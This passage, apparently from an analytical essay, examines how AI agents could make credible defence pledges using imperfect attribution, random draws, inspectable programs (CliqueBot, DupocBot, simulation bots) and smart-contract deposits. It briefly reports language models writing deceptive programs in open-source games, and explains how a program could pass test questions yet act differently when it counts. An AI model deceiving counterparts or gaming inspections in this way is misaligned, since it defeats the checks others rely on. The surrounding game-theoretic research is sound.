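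With these numbers, neither side would have a reason to fight even if the defender missed half of all real attacks and wrongly blamed the challenger for half of the protégé's provocations. If the challenger held only 0.1 of the good, however, it would have more to gain from attacking, so the defender would have to recognise at least 80 per cent of its attacks to deter it.

The disputants can also change the error rates. A challenger that hides evidence of its attack lowers r, and a protégé that fakes an attack on itself raises f. Outsiders can interfere as well. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) describes a hypothetical theft of the plans for a fighter jet from an American contractor's computers. The intrusion seems to come from China, but other parties could easily have made it look that way. The paper recommends retaliating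 hard when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a formal model with several possible attackers and a defender who sees only an unreliable signal of who is responsible. The defender in the model is the victim, so the results apply to a third party only by analogy. The defender can improve deterrence by committing in advance, but should not always commit to retaliating more after every signal. Deterrence also improves when the defender fails to notice an attack it would have blamed on the wrong party.

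Some improvements in attribution backfire, however, and Baliga and colleagues count seeking too much certainty among them. In the running example, this could happen if the defender adopted a strict standard of proof that reduced f from 0.5 to almost zero but also reduced r from 0.9 to 0.3. The protégé was already behaving itself, and the challenger would now gain by attacking.

False accusations can also weaken deterrence, because a challenger that may be punished anyway has less reason not to attack. If r is 0.5, attacking is worth 0.25 to the challenger, and leaving the protégé alone is normally worth 0.3. But if the defender wrongly joins a fight against the challenger more than one time in six, leaving the protégé alone is worth less than 0.25, and the challenger does better by attacking.

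In the worst case, the evidence is useless, r equals f, and the pledge works exactly like an unconditional one with a single q. This may help to explain why Benson's theory predicts that a defender that cannot observe the disputants' actions is more likely to choose a probabilistic or unconditional pledge than a conditional one. *Errata* (Benson 2013) states this prediction in full.

### Leaving the decision to a random draw

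A defender with useless evidence can still restrain both sides if its q is between 0.4 and 0.8. Benson defines a probabilistic commitment as a public promise, as credible as a firm one, to intervene with a set probability, which is more exact than diplomatic vagueness. Something outside the defender's control would determine whether it intervenes.

In his example, a defender that wants a 25 per cent chance of intervening could promise to act if two randomly chosen world leaders are both taller than a third leader. (The chance is actually one in three, since each of the three is equally likely to be the shortest.) Many real treaties similarly leave the decision to an outside body whose choice nobody knows when the allies sign.

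The general idea is older. RAND's summary of the paper *Randomization of Threats and Promises* describes random choice as a way to make indivisible things divisible. A storage firm that can only cut off a thief completely or not at all can still threaten a 60 per cent chance of a complete cut-off. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling similarly objected to the assumption that a trip wire either works or doesn't, when there is a range of probabilities in between.

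An AI defender could use code to draw lots, as suggested earlier. This design is an inference from Benson's idea and has not been published. The defender would announce the odds and name a source of random numbers that neither it nor the disputants could predict or control, such as a public lottery. If an attack occurred, the next number from that source would determine whether the defender came. A treaty could contain the same rule, but a government that disliked the result could ignore it. The program would have to make the defender come when the draw required it and prevent it from coming otherwise, because coming anyway would raise q.

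The draw has to come after the attack. If the defender drew the number a month earlier and published it, q would already be 1 or 0 when the dispute began, and neither value restrains both sides. Keeping the result secret would help only until somebody leaked it. The defender would also be tempted to reveal a result that deterred the challenger, so others could infer the opposite result from its silence.

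Even with a late draw, the challenger could attack, wait for the number and withdraw if the defender was coming. With q at 0.6, it would fight the protégé alone four times in ten, for an average payoff of 0.5. Otherwise it would go back to its 0.3, minus whatever it had lost in the failed attempt. Attacking would be better for the challenger than not attacking unless it would lose more than about 0.13 of the good in a failed attempt. The pledge should therefore oblige the defender to respond even if the challenger has withdrawn. It also needs a rule on whether a second attack leads to a second draw, or the challenger could keep attacking until a draw kept the defender out.

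A defender can also combine a random draw with a condition. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of real attacks, but the protégé fakes attacks so well that the defender also blames the challenger for 90 per cent of the fights the protégé provokes. If the defender always joined when it blamed the challenger, the protégé would gain by provoking fights, because 90 per cent is above the limit of 80. If it instead joined with a probability of 60 per cent, it would join 57 per cent of the fights the challenger started and 54 per cent of those the protégé provoked. Both figures are between 40 and 80 per cent, so neither side would gain by starting a fight.

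### Terms the drafter has to define

The meaning of a clause must be settled beforehand if a program will act on it without human approval, whereas diplomats can argue about it after something has happened. Several of the usual terms are unclear for AI agents.

The commitment needs to list the acts that count as an *attack*. If the word means the first use of force, a challenger can quietly take over some of the protégé's processors, and the protégé will count as the attacker when it forces the challenger out. The storage agent's announcement avoids this problem because the seizure itself triggers the defence. The announcement doesn't cover a challenger that copies its neighbour's data or slows down the neighbour's jobs, and the drafter has to decide whether it should.

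A pledge could define the *attacker* as the agent that did the damage or as the principal behind it. Principals can easily create new agents, so punishing only the agent would deter very little. But always punishing the principal would also hit a firm whose agent had malfunctioned or been taken over by an outsider. The drafter might give the principal a short time to undo the damage before the response begins.

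A *threshold* keeps the defender out of trivial disputes, such as one over a single processor borrowed for a minute. But a challenger can still take a great deal over a year by keeping each seizure just below the threshold, unless the drafter also limits the total.

For *evidence*, the drafter has to choose who reports the attack (the oracle, in a smart contract), how much proof is enough, and what happens when the proof is unclear. The 1939 treaty let the threatened country decide whether a threat was serious enough, which suits a protégé that wants to provoke a fight. The Triple Alliance let the defender judge whether the attack had been provoked, giving a reluctant defender an excuse to stay out. An independent judge avoids both problems if the parties can find one. The standard of proof should reflect the two error rates and the harm that a false trigger would do.

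*Expiry* covers when the pledge ends and when the response ends. If the pledge has a fixed last day, the challenger can wait until it passes. The 1954 treaty had no end date, but either party could leave by giving a year's notice, so the protégé would have had a year to find other protection. American and Chinese measures against an attack were to stop once the United Nations Security Council had taken the steps needed to restore peace. The storage agent ends its response when the thief returns the processors. This gives the thief a reason to return them, but a thief who returns them quickly may suffer almost no penalty.

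## Binding the pledge with inspectable code

The defender can ignore even a carefully drafted legal clause when an attack comes. One remedy is to give the decision to a program that the other parties can read beforehand. Game theorists study this arrangement as a *program game*, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the others' source code and outputs its owner's action. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player could do better by replacing only its own program.

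Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Ordinary players both defect, since each scores more by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose instead that each player submits CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The two programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to a program with different text, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither switches.

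### What the folk theorem allows

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibria, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A set of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is *feasible* and *individually rational*. Feasible means that the players can produce those payoffs through their choice of actions, with any randomising done independently. Individually rational means that each player gets at least what it could still secure if all the others acted to minimise its payoff. The theorem restricts players to programs that are certain to finish running.

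In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem similar to Tennenholtz's, mainly with contracts between human institutions in mind. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains that Kalai's commitment devices, unlike Tennenholtz's programs, cannot make random choices while they run, but their designers can choose at random which device to submit and can keep a device secret.

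The running example shows what the theorem implies for a defence pledge. The challenger holds 0.3 of the good, and the defender loses 0.15 on balance if it fights. A fight has the same payoffs whoever starts it.

| What happens | Challenger | Protégé | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A fight, and the defender stays out | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A fight, and the defender helps the protégé | 0 | 0.8 | −0.15 |

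However the others act, the challenger can be sure of only 0, the protégé of 0.3 and the defender of 0. Peace and an attack that the defender ignores both give everyone at least that much, so some sets of programs sustain peace and others sustain the protégé's abandonment. Here the theorem excludes only outcomes in which the defender sometimes has to fight, because its average payoff would then fall below 0. If the two disputants can also agree on a new division, the theorem allows any peaceful division that gives the challenger between 0 and 0.7, which covers every bargaining range in the earlier table, from q = 0 to q = 1.

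The theorem adds less to a defence pledge than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where programs create a cooperative equilibrium that did not exist before. A defence pledge can be part of a Nash equilibrium without programs, but not of a subgame perfect one, because the defender would rather stay out once an attack has come. A program commits the defender to the pledge in advance, provided that its owner cannot stop it and that the program others inspect is the one that runs.

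### A program for the defender

The simplest program waits to see what happens:

```
DEFENDER, WAITING VERSION
wait until the challenger and the protégé fight
if the challenger started it:  help the protégé
otherwise:                     stay out
```

Here the earlier pledge, to help only the victim of an attack, is written as code that the challenger and the protégé can both read. Neither gains by starting a fight, so the defender's program stays idle and uses none of the defender's resources.

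Others read this program's code, but it doesn't have to read theirs, so a defence pledge is easier to write than most of the programs that theorists study. A defender does need to read other programs in two cases. First, it may have to act before it can see an attack, because the seizure takes only a second or help takes a week to arrive, so it must predict the attack from the challenger's program. Second, there may be several defenders, each willing to fight only alongside the others. In both cases, one program's action can depend on another's, which depends in turn on the first's, and a careless design loops forever. Theorists have found three kinds of program that avoid this problem.

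### Exact matching and proof search

CliqueBot avoids the loop by comparing the text of two programs without analyzing what either does. This makes it extremely fragile, as Cooper and colleagues note. If someone in another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two will defect against each other. A defender built this way would hold a list of approved peaceful programs and treat every other program as an attacker, so it might fight a peaceful challenger whose program differed from an approved one only in the name of a variable.

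A program can instead look for a proof about what the other will do. Critch and colleagues study a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches every proof up to some length k for one showing that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

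When two DupocBots meet, both cooperate if k is large enough. This result is harder to foresee, because each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what would happen, about 95 per cent guessed that the search would run out and both programs would defect.

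The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. "Both DupocBots cooperate" is such a statement, because a short enough proof of it would make both programs cooperate.

The proof avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate." Suppose they verify it. They can also verify that they have done so, and combining that fact with the sentence gives them a proof that they will cooperate, so they cooperate. This reasoning shows that verifying the sentence leads them to cooperate, which proves the sentence. The programs can find that proof, so they cooperate.

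The limit on proof length can change what a program does. Critch and colleagues' mirror-image program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds a proof and defects. Searching every string in alphabetical order would take impossibly long, but the programs can try likely proofs first. Critch and colleagues point out that the search takes a fraction of a second if the right proof is tried first. A defender could presumably publish the proof along with its program.

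### Co-defenders and the wording of their programs

Two CupodBots with a large k defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks more generous than DupocBot because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. The same theorem applies here, since a proof that both defect would make both defect. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt rules like DupocBot's.

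These results don't depend on the payoffs, so they carry over to two defenders who would each rather fight together than alone. Suppose two storage firms protect the same neighbour. A thief locked out by only one of them will move its files to the other, so each firm wants to act only if the other does. Both firms help if their programs are written to help only if there is proof that the other will help. If both programs are instead written to help unless there is proof that the other will stay out, both firms stay out, even though this rule sounds like the firmer promise.

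Critch and colleagues could only conjecture what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the length limit. In their proof system, swapping the names of the two actions throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. CupodBot is DupocBot with the names swapped, so the two must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Critch and colleagues had considered an argument of this kind but found a gap in it, because their proof checker did not treat the two actions alike. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a system that does, so their theorem holds for that system. If one storage firm runs DupocBot and the other runs CupodBot, the firm running CupodBot will cut off the thief alone.

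Programs that try to pre-empt defection can also defect against harmless opponents. One of Critch and colleagues' programs defects if it can prove that "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues report that, by Löb's theorem, it defects. In logic, an if-then statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. By defecting, the program makes "I cooperate" false and the whole statement true, so its defection justifies itself. By analogy, a defender told to strike first whenever restraint would lead to an attack might strike a party that would never have attacked anyone.

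Some other questions remain open because it is hard to prove that a search will fail. If a program helps only when it searches for a short proof and finds none, then to verify that it will help, other programs need a proof that no short proof exists. Logicians don't know whether such a proof fits within the same length limit. A defender's program should therefore help when it finds a proof, because other programs may be unable to verify help that depends on a failed search, even if that help is just as certain.

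### Running the other program

Proofs may be impossible to find when the other program is a large neural network, but a program can still run its opponent to see what it does. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in 2019 with εGroundedπBot, where ε is a small probability and π is the rule by which the program responds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, εGroundedπBot cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

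When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each has the same chance, ε, of stopping. If ε is 5 per cent, the chain contains 20 programs on average. Each answer then passes back up the chain, and both real programs cooperate. The design reacts only to what the opponent does, so rewriting the opponent's code without changing its behaviour makes no difference.

A defender that had to act before an attack could use the same device:

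```
DEFENDER, PREDICTING VERSION
with probability ε:    stay out
otherwise:             run the challenger's program against this one
    if it attacks:     send help to the protégé
    if it does not:    stay out
```

With ε at 5 per cent, a challenger that always attacks faces the defender 95 per cent of the time and receives an average payoff of 0.025. If it never attacks, the defender does not intervene and the challenger keeps its payoff of 0.3. The protégé gains nothing by attacking, since the defender does not help it when it does.

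The challenger can do better with a program that attacks only 20 per cent of the time. The defender's test run also shows an attack 20 per cent of the time, but it uses separate random numbers from the real event, so four out of five real attacks meet no defender (ignoring ε). An attack is worth 0.4 on average, which raises the challenger's overall average to 0.32. If the defender made ten test runs and sent help after any attack in them, the most the challenger could gain would fall from 0.02 to about 0.002, but it would still benefit from attacking at some low rate.

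The waiting program doesn't have this problem, because it responds to the attack itself. A defender that can afford to wait should therefore wait.

### Why three players are harder

The predicting defender runs only the challenger's program. To find out who would start a fight, it should also run the protégé's, but the original design fails when every program runs two others, because the simulations multiply faster than the stopping chance can end them. Cooper and colleagues show that when the stopping chance ε is below one half, the probability of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 5 per cent, the programs would run for ever about 95 times in 100.

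Running only one of the others, chosen at random, solves the problem in some games. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, it can sustain cooperation if ε is at most one third, because a player that sees a defection can punish everybody by defecting too. It fails when the punishment has to fall on the guilty player alone. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which one player can transfer money between the other two. If it runs one of them and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether that player defected first or was retaliating for a defection it saw in a simulation further down the chain. A defender that helps only the victim of an attack faces the same difficulty.

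In their solution, all the programs read the same public sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε and treats the count as the number of rounds already played. It reconstructs those rounds by running every program on shortened versions of the sequence. It then applies its rule to this history, for example by punishing whoever defected first. Each simulated program has fewer rounds to reconstruct than the program simulating it, so the process ends. The simulated programs cannot detect that they are being simulated. However, the programs need to store and reuse results, or the average running time can be infinite.

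With shared randomness, Cooper and colleagues recover nearly the whole folk theorem. Their programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave every player strictly better off than the worst the others could do to it. If a challenger ties its attacks to the public random numbers, the others can detect this in the reconstructed rounds. They can also detect the use of private randomness and count it as a breach. The public lottery suggested earlier for drawing lots could supply the public numbers.

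The theorem does not cover the defender in the running example, because the defender gets 0 in peace, which is not strictly more than the 0 it could always get by staying out. A small fee from the protégé, paid as long as peace lasts, would meet the condition.

Without shared randomness, simulation cannot achieve every outcome the folk theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example in which three pirates have stolen 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate can instead try to run off with 14 or hire a lawyer, and if two pirates hire lawyers, everybody gets 9. Programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot sustain full cooperation here, because a pirate can cheat on some occasions and not on others, and the other pirates cannot reliably tell which kind of occasion they are on.

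Games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action, are an exception. The earlier money-transfer example is such a game, and its programs can sustain cooperation without shared randomness if ε is below one sixth. The defence game is not, because the defender's help hurts the challenger only if the challenger attacks. Cooper and colleagues' results show that their own design cannot sustain peace in the running example without shared randomness, which agrees with the calculation for the occasional attacker. The storage firm could get round this by cutting off any challenger whose program attacked in a test run, but it would then punish firms that had not attacked in reality.

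### When the code is only partly readable

So far every program has had the full text of the others. Duclaux and colleagues also study *partial transparency*, in which a program receives only a set of probabilities about which program it faces. These might be based, for example, on the opponent belonging to a certain family of programs, or on its answers to some test questions.

They prove that transparency does not help if each of two players can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. The only outcomes that programs can then sustain in a pure equilibrium, where nobody randomises over programs, are the ordinary pure equilibria of the underlying game. Test questions have this weakness, because a program can behave well on every question and differently elsewhere. Testing deters such a switch only if the program cannot tell a test from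 the real event. A challenger that cannot distinguish a program that fights from one that stays out has learned nothing about the defence pledge, however much code it has seen.

Duclaux and colleagues had eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect, play the Prisoner's Dilemma described above. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each program cooperated if it put enough probability, called its *caution*, on opponents with which it would cooperate. They calculated the equilibria at each setting and also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common.

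Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required a probability of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about the text of the code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. In a few narrow bands below the thresholds, populations cycled without settling.

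These thresholds come from eight simple programs in a two-player game, and some depend on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proving that a search fails. They should not be treated as targets for real systems. However, the running example suggests that deterrence can work even when a program is only partly readable. The challenger is deterred once it puts the chance of intervention at 0.4, so it does not need to be certain that the program will fight, but it does need information about the part of the program that decides whether the defender intervenes.

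### Showing the code without giving away secrets

Opening a program to inspection can also reveal things its owner has good reason to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. One has an army that may be weak or strong, and a vulnerability in one of two places. If it lets inspectors in to prove that its army is strong, they will also find the vulnerability, which the other country can exploit in a sneak attack. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, and war can follow because its rival does not believe it is strong.

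DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional on the other side's program. Each player submits a program that reveals its private information only to players whose programs do the same and follow an agreed plan. If one player submits anything else, the others share information only with each other and punish the deviator. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem showing that the players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them, knowing its own private information but not the others', at least what it would get under punishment. This includes every efficient outcome that meets this condition, where efficient means that no player could do better without another doing worse. A defender could use such a program to show its strength and response plan only to a challenger whose own program would not exploit that information.

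The proof uses devices that, like CliqueBot, recognise one another exactly. DiGiovanni and Clifton then build a less strict version based on simulation. It works for more than two players because a shared random signal makes all the programs stop simulating at the same depth. Programs sometimes cooperate without checking, so a deviator can gain up to (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2 per cent of that payoff when ε is 1 per cent.

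Showing the program may itself give away the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy code separate from the private information. Alternatively, the parties could place copies of their agents in a sealed environment, where the copies read each other in full and report only the agreed decisions. If a copy tried to pass on anything that another party's device had blocked, the environment would delete everything inside it. Whether anyone can read a real neural network well enough for this is a separate question about methods for checking AI systems.

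### Language models that write the programs

Most of these programs exist only as a few lines of pseudo-code, but language models can help write and interpret them in practice. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether leading models could predict what a submitted program would do and classify its strategy. They also had the models submit their own programs, both in pairs and in populations where more successful programs spread. The models wrote cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive programs, and adapted them over repeated games. The deceptive programs matter most for a pledge because they suggest that a model may try to mislead others even when they can read its program's source code.

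*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents cannot usefully respond to each other's neural networks directly, because a network is millions of numbers with no readable structure. In the paper's method, each agent's policy is ordinary source code, and a language model rewrites it to do as well as possible against the other agent's current code. After each attempt, the model receives the game score and the results of tests that check whether the code runs. The agents take turns repeating this process. The paper reports that the method solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative task called Level-Based Foraging, in which agents on a grid have to coordinate their movements.

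Coordination games are a mild test because the players mostly want the same thing. A defender's program has to do something its owner will regret when the time comes, and a challenger has a strong incentive to look for gaps in it. Neither set of experiments included a third player that promised to defend another. An obvious next experiment would give three models the roles in the running example and test whether the challenger's model finds the occasional attack that defeats the predicting defender.

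### Choosing among the equilibria

Even with perfect programs, the folk theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Suppose the challenger submits a program that attacks regardless of what anyone else's code contains. The defender's best reply is a program that stays out, since fighting would lower its payoff by 0.15 and could not prevent the attack. The challenger then gets 0.5 and has no reason to change. This equilibrium is as stable as the one in which the defender's program fights any attacker and the challenger does not attack.

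In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with full transparency, the same eight programs had equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation. Every population they simulated starting from those programs ended in full cooperation, but these populations adjusted gradually over many encounters, while a defender may get only one chance to publish its pledge. DiGiovanni and Clifton also warn that agents from different developers may fail to cooperate because they aim for different outcomes, each arguably fair.

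The outcome can depend on who commits first. If the defender publishes the waiting program before the challenger has committed to anything, the challenger's best reply is peace. If the challenger publishes first, the defender's best reply is to stay out. Both therefore have a reason to commit early, a danger known as a commitment race.

Program equilibrium also guarantees only that no owner can gain by changing its program alone. An unopposed attack would raise the challenger's payoff by 0.2, so the challenger could offer the defender 0.1 to submit a program that stays out, and both would gain at the protégé's expense. Readable code would at least let the protégé see that the defender would no longer protect it. The defender would have reason to refuse the bribe only if accepting it also meant losing more than 0.1, and the program alone does not impose that loss.

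## Binding the pledge with a smart contract and a deposit

The owner of a readable program can still sell out the protégé, but a deposit can make that too expensive. The storage firm could leave its $40,000 with a neutral party, though everyone would then have to trust that party to return or confiscate the money at the right time. A smart contract can replace the neutral party. It is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that can hold money and pay it out under rules anyone can read. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025) argue in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* that nobody can change such a contract once it is deployed, so a player's commitment is as secure as the network.

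### From deposit to payout

A contract could hold a defence pledge as follows.

1. The defender sends the deposit to the contract, whose code names the protégé, the trigger, the help required, the oracle and the last day of the pledge.
2. The challenger and the protégé read the code and check that the money is there.
3. If somebody reports an attack, the oracle tells the contract whether the challenger attacked the protégé.
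4. If it did, the contract carries out whatever aid it controls and gives the defender a deadline for the rest.
5. At the deadline, the oracle reports whether the defender helped, and the contract returns the deposit or takes it.
6. If the last day passes without a confirmed attack, the contract returns the deposit.

The contract controls very little of the aid. It can pay money, so it could fully carry out the insurance-like promise that Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay describe. It can also control access to a digital resource whose software is built to follow it. The storage firm could build its system to check the contract before opening any file. Once a seizure was confirmed, the system would lock the thief out without anyone's approval. But the firm still owns the machines and could reconnect the thief by hand. The contract can't prevent that, or make soldiers, engineers or other software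 act. In those cases, it can only reward help or penalize failure to help.

A smart contract also cannot detect whether the promised help arrived. In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, Hubáček and Yeo call it unrealistic to assume that a contract can determine what happened in an arbitrary real-world game. They cite a proof that contracts cannot settle even a sale unless a trusted party attests to what the buyer and seller each did.

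### How large the deposit has to be

In the running example, the deposit must be slightly more than 0.15, the defender's net loss from intervening. Hubáček and Yeo's rule for two players who have agreed on a plan gives the same amount. Each player deposits the most it could get in any outcome, minus the least it could get by following the plan, plus a margin. The defender can get at most 0 and gets −0.15 if the plan requires it to fight.

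The deposit must be larger if the oracle is unreliable. Suppose the oracle has the same probability e of misreporting a defender that helped as one that stayed out. With a deposit of D, a defender that stays out loses (1 − e)D on average, and one that helps loses 0.15 + eD. The defender therefore helps only if D is more than 0.15/(1 − 2e). This minimum is about 0.19 when e is 0.1, 0.30 when e is 0.25, and 0.75 when e is 0.4. If e is 0.5 or more, no deposit is large enough.

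The deposit can also be too large. Suppose the defender's cost of intervening is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.3, and nobody knows it until the attack comes, when the defender finds out. The defender fights if the cost is less than the deposit, so a deposit of 0.12 gives a q of 0.4, and a deposit of 0.24 gives a q of 0.8. If the pledge applies whoever starts the fight, neither disputant gains by fighting when the deposit is between these two amounts. A deposit in that range produces the kind of probabilistic commitment that Benson recommends without a random draw.

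### Burning the deposit or paying it to the protégé

Giving a forfeited deposit to the protégé creates an incentive for it to stage an attack on itself, though it seems fair to compensate the party that the defender let down. Suppose a fake attack costs the protégé 0.05 and fools the oracle half the time, while the defender recognizes the fake and stays out. With a deposit of 0.2, the protégé collects 0.1 on average, twice what it spent. The defender could protect its deposit only by joining a fight against a challenger that had done nothing.

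Paying the forfeited deposit to the protégé can even cause a war. Suppose the deposit is 0.25, but intervention would cost the defender 0.4, and both disputants know that it will stay out. The challenger insists on at least 0.5 of the good, as it would without a defender. The protégé expects 0.3 from fighting alone plus 0.25 from the deposit, so it will concede at most 0.45, and no division is acceptable to both. If the contract instead burned the deposit (sent it where nobody could ever spend it), the protégé would concede up to 0.7, and both would accept any division that gave the challenger between 0.5 and 0.7.

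Hubáček and Yeo's contract either returns a player's deposit or burns it, and never pays it to the other player. After the game, each player confirms or denies that it went as planned. If only one confirms, that player loses its deposit and the other gets its own back, so a player gains nothing directly from a false complaint. But a player can still demand money from the other by threatening to complain falsely, and can use a second contract to make the threat binding. Hubáček and Yeo show that a victim who starts with as much money as the extortioner can always counter this. If a protégé's word alone decided whether the defender got its deposit back, the protégé could threaten the defender in the same way, which is a reason to use an independent oracle.

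A compromise is to pay the protégé a small part and burn the rest. With the numbers above, faking an attack is unprofitable if the protégé's part is below 0.1.

### Contracts as cuts in the game tree

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) gives a general method for working out how contracts change a game. The game is drawn as a tree, in which each branch is a move and each end point lists the players' payoffs. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of their own branches before play begins, but must leave at least one move at every point. Everyone then plays the smaller tree, knowing which moves are gone.

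In the defence game with the full tree, the challenger attacks and the defender stays out. If the defender removes its "stay out" branch, the challenger does not attack. A deposit above 0.15 leaves the branch in place but makes it too costly for the defender to choose.

When only one player can deploy a contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other responds. When two players can, the first player's contract can rule out different moves depending on which moves the second's rules out. The first player can therefore threaten to punish the second for deploying a contract the first doesn't want. Being able to deploy the first contract is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one.

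Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for analysing games with two contracts when every player can see all earlier moves. They suspect that the problem is NP-complete with three contracts, which would mean that no known method stays fast as the game grows. If the challenger, protégé and defender each had a contract, the game here would have three, but its tree is small enough to solve by hand.

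### When the challenger commits first

The challenger can also use a contract, by depositing money that it will lose unless it attacks. The deposit must be above 0.3 to make the challenger attack even when the defender is certain to fight, because the challenger would get 0 from that fight and 0.3 from peace. This is twice the deposit the defender needs, but the challenger gets the money back by attacking.

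| Who commits | What follows | Challenger | Protégé | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Attack, and the defender stays out | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Defender first, to fight any attacker | Peace | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Challenger first, to attack regardless | The defender makes no pledge, and the challenger attacks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both, without seeing the other's contract | Attack, and the defender fights | 0 | 0.8 | −0.15 |

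If the challenger commits first, it gets only what it would have had if nobody could commit. Deploying its contract is still worthwhile because the contract makes a later pledge pointless.

Given the last row, a careful challenger should hesitate. If it commits to attack regardless, it gains on average only if its chance of being first is above 60 per cent. It can avoid this risk with a contract that takes effect only if no defence pledge was recorded earlier. It then gets 0.5 if it is first and keeps its 0.3 if it is not, so trying cannot leave it worse off. This makes a race to commit more likely, and whoever keeps the ledger can decide who wins. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that block producers, who order transactions, can see others' commitments and insert a transaction just ahead of them. A challenger could pay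 a block producer up to 0.2 for first place and still be no worse off than in peace.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call this use of contracts a *Stackelberg attack*. They illustrate it with the letters of last resort, in which a new British prime minister secretly tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. In their version, the enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter demands retaliation. The prime minister must then either order retaliation and bring on the attack, or forbid it and leave the country undefended. A challenger could likewise commit to attacking any protégé that somebody pledges to defend.

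One of their abstract examples comes close to a defence pledge. A challenger threatens a second player with a bad outcome unless it gives in, which would hurt a third player, the defender, most. The defender can prevent this by promising a response that it would rather not make, but that would leave the second player better off resisting than giving in. The threat would then backfire, so the challenger never makes it. This works if the defender commits first, before the challenger makes its threat. If it commits last, the other two have already settled what they will do, and everyone knows that the defender would not choose a response that hurts itself.

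Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can commit, in whatever order. The defence game lacks this property, as it must for a pledge to change anything. A designer can, however, make the contract harder to abuse. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, both sides leave deposits and the contract checks a disputed item against a digital fingerprint. The seller can threaten to withhold the item unless the buyer commits to disputing a correct delivery, which costs the buyer its deposit. If the item is worth more to the buyer than the price and the deposit together, the buyer complies. The seller gains nothing from this, so the attack requires some malice.

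The second escrow is resilient. A buyer who disputes a delivery has to put up a deposit, which the seller can match. An oracle decides who gets the money only if the seller matches the deposit. A seller who forced a false dispute might lose, since the oracle sometimes errs. The limits on the deposit depend on the oracle's error rate. For a price of 100 and an oracle that is wrong one time in ten, the deposit has to be between about 11 and 900. A defence contract could use this design by requiring a protégé that reports an attack to put up a deposit and letting the accused challenger contest the report. It is unknown whether the design would remain resilient with three parties.

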